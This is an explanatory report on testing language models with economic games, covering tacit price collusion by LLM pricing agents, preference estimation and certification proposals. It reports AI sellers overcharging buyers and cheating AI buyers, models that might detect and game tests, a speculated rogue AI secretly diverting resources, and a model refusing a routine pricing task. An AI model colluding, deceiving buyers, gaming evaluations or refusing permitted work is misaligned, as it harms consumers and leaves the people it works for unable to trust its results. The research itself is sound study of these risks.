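One proposal is to use the games of experimental economics, which researchers have run with human volunteers for about half a century. Each game corresponds to a familiar legal or political concern.

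| Concern | Game | What happens | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Repeated price setting | Two sellers choose prices over many rounds | Whether prices move towards the competitive or the monopoly level |
| Honesty with other people's money | Trust game | One player hands over money, which grows, and the other decides how much to return | Whether the model returns less when the temptation changes |
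| Fair division | Ultimatum game | One player proposes a split, and both get nothing if the other refuses | Whether offers depend on the model's role and the risk of refusal |
| Shared resources | Common-pool game | Players draw on a stock that can run out | Whether the model overuses the stock, and how it responds as the stock shrinks |

The evaluator varies the payoffs, roles and wording, then infers the model's preferences from its choices, a method economists call revealed preference. Results from human participants provide a benchmark. The formulas that describe preferences can also generate examples for retraining the model, and the evaluator can then test it in situations it has not seen.

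Chen and colleagues want these tests to lead to certificates, each covering one version of a model with particular instructions, tools and powers. A certificate would lapse if any of these changed. In a light version of the scheme, a developer that passed the tests, documented them and disclosed information about its training signal would get a "safe harbour". If the model later caused harm, courts would presume the developer had not been negligent unless the other side proved otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, giving insurers a reason to demand good tests.

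A safe harbour makes sense only if the tests predict what a model does in use. Chen and colleagues accept this, and their evidence so far is mixed. Training GPT-4o on a few hundred examples derived from a formal model of moral reasoning raised its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards from 0.22 to 0.84, but did not reduce its tendency to make up facts. Both results come from benchmarks, so they don't show whether a certified model would injure fewer people. A legal presumption based on them could make it harder for an injured person to win a case.

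A company might also train its model to recognise the famous games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the specific payoffs and stories in each test secret. They would treat deliberate test detection the way emissions law treats devices that cut a car's pollution only during an inspection.

### A harm that researchers can calculate

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, each unit costs them $20, and buyers purchase 100 − p units when the price is p dollars. A seller that charges more than $20 risks losing every customer to a rival that charges slightly less, so competition pushes the price down to $20. This is the competitive price, which sellers reach when each maximizes its profit in the current round alone. If their products differed, the competitive price would be somewhat above cost.

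A monopolist, with no rival to fear, would choose the price that makes the following profit as large as possible:

profit = (p − 20) × (100 − p)

The answer is $60. Two sellers acting as one would choose the same price.

Now suppose two language models set the prices and both settle at $24.40. Sales fall from 80 units to 75.6. People who still buy pay an extra $4.40 per unit, or about $333 in total, which goes to the sellers. The other 4.4 units go unsold. Buyers valued these at between $20 and $24.40, on average $2.20 more than they cost to make, so buyers lose about another $10 that nobody receives.

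| Price | Units sold | Loss to buyers | Gain to sellers | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 80 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $24.40 | 75.6 | $342 | $333 | $10 |
| $60.00 | 40 | $2,400 | $1,600 | $800 |

The figures are rounded, which is why the middle row seems to be a dollar out.

Researchers often put such results on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly). Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, use a collusion index based on profits:

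index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The ratio here is 333 / 1,600, or about 0.21. The price has moved only 11% of the way from $20 to $60, so the same behaviour can look about half as serious in a study that reports prices as in one that reports profits.

We still have to choose whose gains and losses to count. By the definition used here, the harm is the buyers' loss of $342. Someone who cares equally about buyers and sellers would subtract the sellers' gain and get a net loss of $10. But the disagreement is explicit, and both sides can use the same table.

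A simulated market of this kind does well on all six conditions for measurement. The program records every price and sale, and the researcher can work out the competitive price beforehand. The number of rounds is the denominator. The researcher assigns a model to each seller and can rerun the same market with a different model or a simple rule instead. Each round's loss is visible immediately, although models may need many rounds to settle on a price. Anyone with API access can repeat the experiment.

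In a real market, outsiders may see the prices but usually don't know the sellers' costs. If the cost had risen to $24.40, a price of $24.40 would be fully competitive and the harm would be zero. Even a small mistake about the cost changes the estimated harm. A researcher who thought the cost was $21 would put the buyers' loss at $263, and one who thought it was $19 would put it at $423.

The counterfactual can be just as uncertain in court. The US Supreme Court (1993) considered a claim that cigarette makers had coordinated to raise the price of cheap generic brands. List prices rose twice a year from 1986 to 1989, but smokers often paid less because of coupons and other promotions. Sales of generics were also growing, so rising demand could explain rising prices just as well. The claim required showing that sales would have grown even faster without the alleged scheme, which the court called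 "difficult to prove in the best of circumstances".

Nachbar (2026) argues in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement* that the law doesn't require anyone to measure competition in a whole market, only to show what particular conduct changed. That still requires evidence of cause and effect, which is much easier to get from a simulation than from a court record.

### Easy to measure, but not the worst

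The deaths described in the lawsuits against OpenAI followed private conversations and had nothing to do with prices. Researchers who choose subjects that are easy to measure could spend years on small overcharges while these harms continue. The public might also wrongly assume that a model certified in a pricing game is safe in general.

The CyberCat Institute argues that control of markets and supply chains might give an AI "perhaps the most powerful leverage over the physical world". It imagines a rogue system that causes a deep recession, or one that secretly diverts resources to a goal of its own for years. These harms would be enormous, but they are hypothetical, and a secret diversion of resources would be about as hard to measure as harm in private chat. The argument suggests that economic harms could be very serious, but it doesn't show that the serious ones can be measured.

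More modest replies are stronger. Minor losses add up. If pricing software cost 10 million households an extra dollar a week, they would lose $520 million a year. Simulated markets also make it easier to check whether one kind of test predicts the results of another. Bean and colleagues needed a large experiment with people to do this for medical advice, but a researcher could compare a model's answers about pricing with its behaviour in hundreds of simulated markets without recruiting anyone. This is a good reason to do some safety research on economic decisions, though not to do less on chat.

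### Artificial markets

A market with two sellers, one product and a known demand curve leaves out most of what real firms deal with, such as new competitors, advertising, stock shortages and customers who wait for a sale. The best evidence that these omissions matter comes from researchers connected with CyberCat itself.

Eschenbaum and colleagues studied Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round, and updates the table as it plays. Earlier studies had found that two such programs could learn to keep prices high without being instructed to, but those studies tested programs only with the partners they had trained with. When Eschenbaum and colleagues matched programs from separate training runs, the programs consistently went back to competitive play, because each had learned to respond to one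 particular partner. Further learning could restore the high prices, but it took so many rounds that it would probably be impractical in a real market.

The choice of program is another weakness. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of these experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices.

A firm can give an off-the-shelf language model a pricing job without first training it for millions of rounds against a particular rival, so the breakdown that Eschenbaum and colleagues found may not apply. But the training data probably included discussions of the standard games, and the model may respond to a familiar story or turn of phrase instead of the payoffs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises the question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. *LLMs4All*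 (2025) suggests using language models to simulate thousands of participants, because economics experiments often have small samples or artificial settings. This would allow larger samples, but it wouldn't make the setting less artificial or settle what the models' behaviour is evidence of.

The best reply is evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption decisions at a chain's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from local conditions. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors, but not at local monopolies.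 In areas with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations predict demand, since a monopoly would benefit from that too. It suggests that the danger found in simulated markets is real. However, the study inferred which stations used the software, and it covered a period before today's language models were available. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites evidence that collusion in this market took a couple of years to develop, and shows that in a simulation, newer algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster than Q-learning. Neither result shows how large an overcharge to expect from a language model. Researchers would need records from firms that use one to estimate that.

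### What money leaves out

Calculations like the one above measure what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose the product is an asthma inhaler. The table values the 4.4 unsold inhalers at only $10 more than they cost to make, because the people who went without would not have paid $24.40. Some of them may have needed an inhaler badly but been unable to afford the extra $4.40. The smallest number in the row could then represent the most serious harm. When a user dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, there may be no purchase from which to calculate a loss.

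Economic experiments can record outcomes besides money, such as how many people went without an inhaler and who they were. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests models in economic roles for deception, discrimination and misuse of private data. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets for expert services, in which the buyer can't tell whether a repair or treatment was necessary. Cheating in these markets is closer to bad medical advice than overcharging for a ticket is. When the markets were repeated, AI sellers often cheated AI buyers, who focused mainly on price and did too little to punish dishonesty.

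These tests broaden what economics can cover, but the objection still holds for grief, delusion and suicide.

### High prices that may be lawful

A researcher may measure a high price and find that nobody has broken the law. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement or message between them, and the US Supreme Court described this in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". Two firms that separately gave their pricing to language models might never have discussed anything. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that high prices set by algorithms don't always involve even tacit collusion.

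But a loss can be a harm even if it's legal. The buyers in the example lose $342 whether or not the sellers agreed on anything. If the law doesn't cover the loss, legislators have more reason to want it measured.

The law also covers more conduct than the 1993 ruling might suggest, particularly when competitors share software. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US appeals court ruling of 29 July 2026 on casino hotels in Atlantic City. Guests allege that the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into the same AI pricing program and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The court found the claim plausible but did not decide whether the hotels had conspired. In Financier Worldwide's *Q&A*, however, a lawyer notes that US courts have generally rejected federal antitrust claims when a program uses only public information, although the Department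 of Justice has not endorsed a blanket rule.

In the UK, the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), needs evidence of an agreement or a "concerted practice" to enforce the main ban on collusion. But the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) explains that the regulator may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without showing that the firms reached any understanding. The CMA could therefore have grounds to act on two models that kept a price at $24.40, even if their owners had never been in contact.

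## Experiments with language models that set prices

Two sellers can keep prices high for years without agreeing to do so. Economists explained how this works long before software set prices, and researchers have now tested whether it also happens when language models set them.

### Why high prices can last

Suppose two sellers offer identical products and would each earn $50 a week at the monopoly price. If one charges a cent less, it takes every customer and earns almost $100 that week. If they compete only once, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price falls to cost. If they compete every week, the rival can respond to an undercut. In the simplest version of the theory, it does so by pricing at cost forever, so neither seller makes a profit again.

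Whether undercutting pays then depends on how patient the sellers are. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next week's profit. Keeping the price high is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth 100. The high price can last if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. Each seller has to value next week's profit at half of this week's or more.

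Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a version that also covers products that differ:

δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from undercutting − competitive profit)

Most of the experiments below use the same simulated market. Each unit costs 1 to make, the products differ slightly, and customers can choose to buy nothing. Two competing sellers would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.39 in this market. This is lower than 1/2 because a seller that undercuts its rival can't win all of the rival's customers. With four sellers the threshold is about 0.56, because each has more customers to gain by undercutting.

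Real firms should pass these thresholds easily. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar of tomorrow's profit is worth more than 99.9 cents today. The theory therefore allows high prices in almost any market where a few sellers can see and respond to each other's prices quickly, but it also allows competitive prices in the same markets. An experiment is needed to find out which outcome the sellers will reach because, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory only describes which outcomes are possible.

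Researchers usually report the result on the profit index introduced earlier, where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. This index can mislead because, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, profits fall when sellers charge more than the monopoly price and lose too many customers. In the earlier example with a cost of $20 and a monopoly price of $60, prices of $30 and $90 both give an index of 0.44, though buyers lose $750 at the first price and $3,150 at the second. Since the index can be low even when prices are very high, researchers need to report the price as well.

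### Pricing programs before language models

The best-known early experiment used Q-learning programs, which learn prices by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that these programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one undercut the other, a period of low prices followed, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the original code in another programming language and got the same result, with profit gains of 70% to 90% on the scale above. This makes a programming error an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't make the simulation more realistic.

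The result depends heavily on how the programs learn. Suppose a program charges $7 and its rival charges $8. A simple program learns only what it earned at $7. A more sophisticated one also works out what it would have earned at $6 or $7.90. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared the two kinds in a market where each unit cost 2 and a monopolist would charge 10. The sophisticated programs' prices quickly fell almost to cost, while the simple programs' prices settled far above it.

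Neither the simple nor the sophisticated programs gave any weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment can't explain the high prices. The simple programs got stuck because, once both competitors had settled on a high price that seemed profitable, nothing they learned made a lower one look better. Telling them only that lower prices sell more units reduced prices considerably. When Asker and colleagues had the programs give weight to future profits, even the sophisticated ones charged more than the competitive price, but less than the simple ones.

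The timing of price updates also affects outcomes. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices reached roughly competitive results if they never updated at the same moment. High prices in a simulation can therefore come from the software's design rather than from sellers deterring each other.

Assad and colleagues studied pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations. They counted a station as having adopted the software if its behaviour changed abruptly on at least two of four measures within four weeks. The measures included how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. About 20% of stations met this test. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them had adopted, compared with areas where none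 had. Margins are only part of the price, so the percentage increase at the pump was smaller.

Once all the stations in an area had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. That resembles punishment, since a station gains little from a cut that its rival matches at once. Assad and colleagues could not see which software each station used, so they can't say whether the effect requires rivals to use the same software.

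### Two copies of GPT-4

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models can set prices without first training in a market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used.

The researchers first checked whether each of five models could find the best price with no competitor. GPT-4 found it in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case citing concern about manipulating prices.

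In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each ran a firm for 300 periods. In every period, each copy received its production cost, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The copies could not communicate. The researchers did not reveal how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer program, and the instructions did not mention collusion.

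The researchers compared two sets of instructions, P1 and P2, neither of which would look suspicious to a shop owner. Both made long-run profit the top priority and included a direction to explore different strategies. P1 also included the statement that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

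Prices exceeded the competitive level under both instructions. In the 21 runs with P2, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69. Profits averaged 28.6 per firm, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of about 0.55. In the 21 runs with P1, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum.

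P2 mentions that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and P1 doesn't, but this omission doesn't seem to explain the gap. The P1 sellers consistently said the statement was true when Fish and colleagues asked them. The wording apparently changed the focus of the models' writing, with P1 sellers writing more about maintaining prices and P2 sellers more about undercutting.

The main finding held when demand changed randomly and when one firm had a quality advantage. When one firm used P1 and the other used P2, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the P2 firm charged less than the P1 firm and earned more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit index works out to about 0.43, so the newer model still charged more than the competitive price, but less profitably than GPT-4.

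### Testing for fear of a price war

The models' notes suggest that prices stayed high because the models were avoiding price wars. Of 88,419 sentences about their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But those 239 sentences are a tiny share of the text, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what drives its choices.

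Fish and colleagues tested whether sentences about avoiding a price war affected prices. They returned to an early point in a finished run, replaced one seller's plans with such a sentence, deleted its other notes, and had it choose a price again. They did this 3,024 times, and the new prices averaged 0.039 higher, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Deleting the notes could have affected prices by itself. But when the researchers made the same deletion and inserted a sentence about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038 instead of rising. The deletion can't explain both the rise and the fall, so the inserted sentences must have had an effect. That effect was small and doesn't account for most of the overcharge.

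There is less evidence that the sellers punished each other. Fish and colleagues estimated how each price depended on the two prices before it:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + d × rival's last price + error

Under P1, d was 0.103 and γ was 0.484. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, the seller's next price was about 0.01 lower on average, and part of that reduction carried over into later periods. Under P2, d was 0.022. In the simple theory, a single undercut brings the price down to the competitive level. An average can hide occasional severe price wars, but these sellers seem to have been more cautious about starting a price war than harsh in responding to a price cut.

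### Sellers with different aims, data and models

Real competitors seldom give their software the same instructions and information. Keppo and colleagues used an open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 to test how much such differences matter. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

When two language models were instructed to value next period's profit at 95% of today's, they charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one model was instructed to maximize only today's profit, and to 7% when both kept the original instruction but only one had access to its rival's past prices. When a model with the original instruction competed against a Q-learning program, prices never stabilized and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference, as prices were still 21% above that level.

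These results match the direction the theory predicts better than the size. If one seller cares only about today, no threat can stop it from undercutting, so the simple theory predicts a fully competitive price, but the price increase was still 10%.

The choice of model may matter more than the differences between sellers. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers set prices 57% above the competitive price. Sellers that differed in patience priced 36% above it, and sellers that differed in data priced 42% above it, so even the mismatched pairs charged more than the matched DeepSeek pair. These figures come from five runs per condition. GPT-5-mini also did badly on a basic check. Two sellers that gave no weight to future profit should have charged 1.47, but they charged about 1.05, which barely covered their costs.

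The study also reports, correctly, that collusion weakens as sellers are added. But its percentages exaggerate the decline because they compare prices in every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price should be lower when there are more sellers. Using the same demand formula and costs, Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers, and the same calculation gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

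| Sellers | Average price | Increase as published | Increase over the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Four sellers therefore overcharged by about as much as two, although they took almost three times as long to settle. Five sellers never settled, and their figure is the lowest price any of them charged in the final period. The price for three sellers, 2.00, is exactly what a monopolist would charge in that market. It is also a round number, and models might settle on one for that reason alone. Fish and colleagues reduced this risk by running their experiments in three currency scales.

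Lee looked at sellers that use different companies' models. In each run, four firms competed for 200 periods, and there were 20 runs for each of 11 combinations of cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. When all four firms used the same model, the profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. Markets with only GPT sellers had no excess profit and would have looked harmless on that measure alone, but they weren't competitive, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

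Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the one-model markets. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the one-model average. Adding Gemini, which started with the highest prices, made a market more collusive, and adding Claude made it less so. All the models were small and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the ranking may not apply to their makers' best models.

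### The same model in a different set-up

A firm also decides what information its model sees, which can affect prices as much as the instructions do. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in a tougher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one set-up, much like that of Fish and colleagues, the model saw a full record of past prices, including its rival's, and set a new price each period. Prices stayed high, and buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other set-up, the model saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods, it chose probabilities for the possible prices, and a program used them to draw each period's price. Prices fell close to the competitive level, and buyers kept 95% of the gains.

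To find out which difference mattered, the researchers went back to the market where products differed slightly and changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the increase, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. With all the changes together, a version of the index based on prices fell to 0.13. Each version of the experiment had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

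Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably keep prices low, however. In one run, a model that was not shown its rival's prices inferred that high prices were still profitable from its own sales figures, which indirectly reflected the rival's prices. The market price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 periods, well above the competitive level and not far from the ceiling of 0.36.

Language models can also be attractive to a firm without raising prices. When Bichler and colleagues matched the second set-up against four standard learning programs, the language model earned 71% to 72% of all profits over 2,000 periods, mainly by undercutting opponents that were still learning. A firm could adopt one for that reason, and the danger of high prices might appear only after its competitors had adopted them too.

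A language model can also write the sellers' instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had one model read the records of simulated markets and repeatedly revise the advice given to two sellers. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The results also held in markets the model had not seen. The advice included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding ties. Total profits did not change significantly, so the advice mainly affected stability and how evenly the sellers shared the profits. Both sellers received the same advice, which real competitors with separate suppliers might not.

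### Whether instructions or penalties help

Fish and colleagues tested an instruction that a regulator might require to fix the problem. They told the sellers that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", which economic theory suggests should work. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as without the instruction. The sellers' notes mentioned price wars more often, possibly because the instruction drew attention to the future.

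In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, directly telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion had a much stronger effect. Two patient sellers cut their average price from 2.31 to 1.04, far below the competitive level. At that price, each firm would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would keep the instruction for long.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways to reduce overcharging by sellers that used DeepSeek-V3.1 to set prices. Without any intervention, P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but the problem was milder than with GPT-4. Average prices were above the competitive level under P1 and slightly below it under P2. Warning the sellers reduced overcharging but did not end it, and the other two measures worked better. Subtracting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits, in proportion to the overcharge, brought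 P1 prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active new competitor at random had the largest effect.

### What a regulator could conclude

The one firm conclusion from these experiments is that language models can arrive at high prices without anyone intending it. Neither a shop owner's good faith nor a model's denial is therefore much reassurance. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

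One experiment is not enough to certify a model as safe or to condemn it, because the same model can price competitively in one set-up and overcharge in another, and its prices also depend on its rivals. A useful test would vary the information and memory the model is given and the competitors it faces. Bichler and colleagues also recommend that firms log the model version, its inputs, the price it recommended and when a person overruled it, so that an investigator could rerun the decisions.

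The petrol station study suggested that authorities could test pricing software before firms use it and flag programs that punish price cuts. With a conventional program, an authority could also look in the code for a rule that does this. A language model has no written pricing rule to inspect, so an authority could only test its behaviour.

Even with good records, it would be hard to decide whom to hold responsible, because the seller that keeps prices up often isn't the one that gains most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise the price but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged slightly less and won more customers. The P1 firm was in the same position when it faced a P2 firm. An investigator who penalised the firm with the highest price could therefore punish one that gained less than its rivals.

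The price increases in these experiments range from almost nothing to more than half the competitive price, depending on simulation choices that a firm would make differently from a researcher. None of the results therefore gives a regulator a figure for the likely overcharge in a real industry.

### Evidence from live markets

No study has yet shown that language models raised prices in a live market. Keppo and colleagues write that firms began using them for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. Fish and colleagues cite a 2025 report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic had adopted generative AI pricing tools, and Anthropic has let Claude set prices in a small shop. But adoption alone doesn't show whether customers paid more than they otherwise would have.

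Evidence on other kinds of pricing software is stronger. Besides the evidence from German petrol stations, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) lists several studies that link algorithms to higher prices in practice, including one on American rental housing. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though such firms may differ from others in ways that also affect markups.

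A convincing study would compare similar local markets in which all, some or none of the sellers had switched to language models, and it would also need data on the sellers' costs. In the German study, researchers could infer which stations had adopted software because those stations suddenly began changing prices in new ways. A firm that replaces an older pricing program with a language model may show no such change, since its prices already change many times a day. Researchers would then have to learn the date of the switch from the firm or its supplier.

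## Tests of preferences and rule-keeping in economic tasks

A pricing experiment shows how a model behaves in one market with one set of instructions. Some economists hope to predict its behaviour in other settings by estimating how much weight it gives to its own gains, other people's gains and fairness. Other researchers instead test whether a model obeys a specific rule, such as a minimum wage, when the rule conflicts with its goal.

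### Turning choices into numbers

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, compared GPT-4o with 112 people who had played the same three games in an earlier experiment. In a simple trust game, the second player either shared the enlarged investment with the investor or kept it. In a simple ultimatum game, the proposer chose between an equal and an unequal split. The third game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first one's choice before deciding. Both players do better if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better still if only the other cooperates.

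GPT-4o played each game 50 times with each of six sets of payoffs, and it had no memory of earlier rounds. Each time, it stated what it would do in either role and what it expected other players to do. The researchers then fitted its choices to a formula for utility, the value a player places on an outcome:

u = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

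Here α measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more. κ is the weight the player gives to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea from Kant's ethics. When the outcome is uncertain, each term is an average over the possible outcomes.

In the trust game, the second player's choices under different payoffs narrow down the value of β, which measures guilt. Suppose the second player can keep 80 points, which leaves the investor with 20, or share so that each gets 50. If κ is zero, keeping is worth 80 − 60β and sharing is worth 50, so the player shares only if β is above 0.5. If sharing gave each player 70 points instead, the player would share if β were above about 0.17.

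| If the second player keeps (second player / investor) | If the second player shares (each) | Guilt needed to share | People who shared | GPT-4o shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 70 | 0.17 | 51% | 100% |
| 90 / 10 | 70 | 0.25 | 40% | 98% |
| 80 / 20 | 60 | 0.33 | 35% | 100% |
| 90 / 10 | 60 | 0.38 | 25% | 98% |
| 80 / 20 | 50 | 0.50 | 27% | 86% |
| 90 / 10 | 50 | 0.50 | 18% | 88% |

People generally shared less often when sharing required more guilt, but GPT-4o nearly always shared. The researchers chose the values of α, β and κ that best explained the choices in all three games together.

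Chen and colleagues report that in the 2025 version of the study, estimated guilt was 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people, while estimated envy was similar, at 0.18 and 0.16. The February 2026 version puts GPT-4o's guilt at 0.61 and its envy at 0.04. The envy estimate therefore seems much less reliable than the guilt estimate, but both versions put guilt well above the human level.

The difference in guilt matters because behaviour in this model changes abruptly at 0.5. Suppose a player can split ten units any way with someone else. Giving away a unit costs the player one unit but reduces their lead by two, so giving is worthwhile if 2β is greater than 1. With a guilt of 0.67, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6.7 = 3.3 and an equal split is worth 5, so the player shares equally. With a guilt of 0.24, keeping everything is worth 7.6, so the player gives nothing. Neither player would give more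 than half, because they would then fall behind.

The human figure describes an average player, so it doesn't imply that everyone would keep all ten units. In the trust games that required a guilt of 0.5, between 18% and 27% of people shared.

The model also has a noise term, λ, which measures how often players choose an option that the formula values less. If one of two options is worth d points more than the other, the chance of choosing it is

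1 / (1 + e^(−d/λ))

The estimate of λ is 7.19 for people and 1.77 for GPT-4o. If two options differed by five points, people would choose the better one about 67% of the time and GPT-4o about 94%.

GPT-4o's choices were predictable and changed little with the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of people who answered cooperation with cooperation ranged from 15% to 50% depending on the payoffs. GPT-4o did so at least 90% of the time in every version, although it predicted that other players would do so only about two thirds of the time. A fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible" would explain this about as well as a strong sense of guilt. Lu and colleagues accept that their numbers summarise behaviour and don't describe what happens inside the model.

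The stakes were also hypothetical. The researchers told GPT-4o that each point represented $0.50, and raising this to $5,000 made no difference. That could mean its preferences are stable, or that imaginary money doesn't affect its answers.

By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason step by step before answering, almost never cooperated, although they did accept offers in the ultimatum game. Strong guilt is therefore not common to all language models, or even to all of one company's models.

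### Training a model to have different preferences

Lu and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to be selfish or moral changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond consistently to payoffs. They also tried to change its preferences by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They trained two versions, each on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with worked solutions. In the "rational" version's examples, a player maximises its own payoff, while in the "moral" version's, a player gives equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

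Fine-tuning had a clear effect in the game the researchers trained on. As second player, the rational version never cooperated, while the moral version reciprocated cooperation 89% of the time. Most of the estimates moved closer to their targets. The rational version's guilt fell to 0.22 (target 0), and the moral version's κ rose to 0.41 (target 0.5). But the rational version's κ rose from 0.05 to 0.17, away from its target of zero.

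The rational version did not become reliably selfish in the other games. In the trust game, it shared 55% of the time, even though keeping the money always paid more. When a proposer in the ultimatum game offered it 15 points out of 100, it refused in every session and was left with only 10. The training may have been better at teaching it to solve one game than at teaching it a general preference for money. Chen and colleagues describe both versions as more coherent than the original, but these choices are hard to reconcile with that description.

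The researchers then asked whether each model would buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The rational version was willing 87.5% of the time if the passengers were co-workers but only 20% if they were family. The moral version was willing about two thirds of the time in both cases. In the standard pricing market, all three versions charged more than the competitive price of 1.47 when the instructions stressed profit. The moral version charged less than the original, at 1.64 compared with 1.84.

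Chen and colleagues also report that, besides the large gain in resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, moral fine-tuning raised accuracy on one part of a social bias test from 0.72 to 0.97. It is surprising that training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas would have this effect. The examples may have taught the model to reason through a problem before answering, regardless of their moral content. Training another copy on 400 worked examples with no moral content would help test this.

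### How easily the preferences change

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, used a version of the dictator game to test models that anyone can download. In this version, one player offers another a share of a pot of money and keeps the whole pot if the other refuses, so a purely selfish player should offer nothing.

Most models offered close to half the pot, whatever its size, but Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing. The researchers estimated guilt for nine models, and eight of the estimates fall between about 1.5 and 3.7 on the scale used above. Comparable estimates for people are roughly 0.4 or 0.5.

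The very high guilt values should be interpreted with some caution. A value above 1 implies that a player would rather destroy some of their own money than be ahead of someone else, but the dictator game doesn't offer that choice. Any value above 0.5 predicts an equal split, so the exact value mostly reflects how tightly a model's offers cluster around half.

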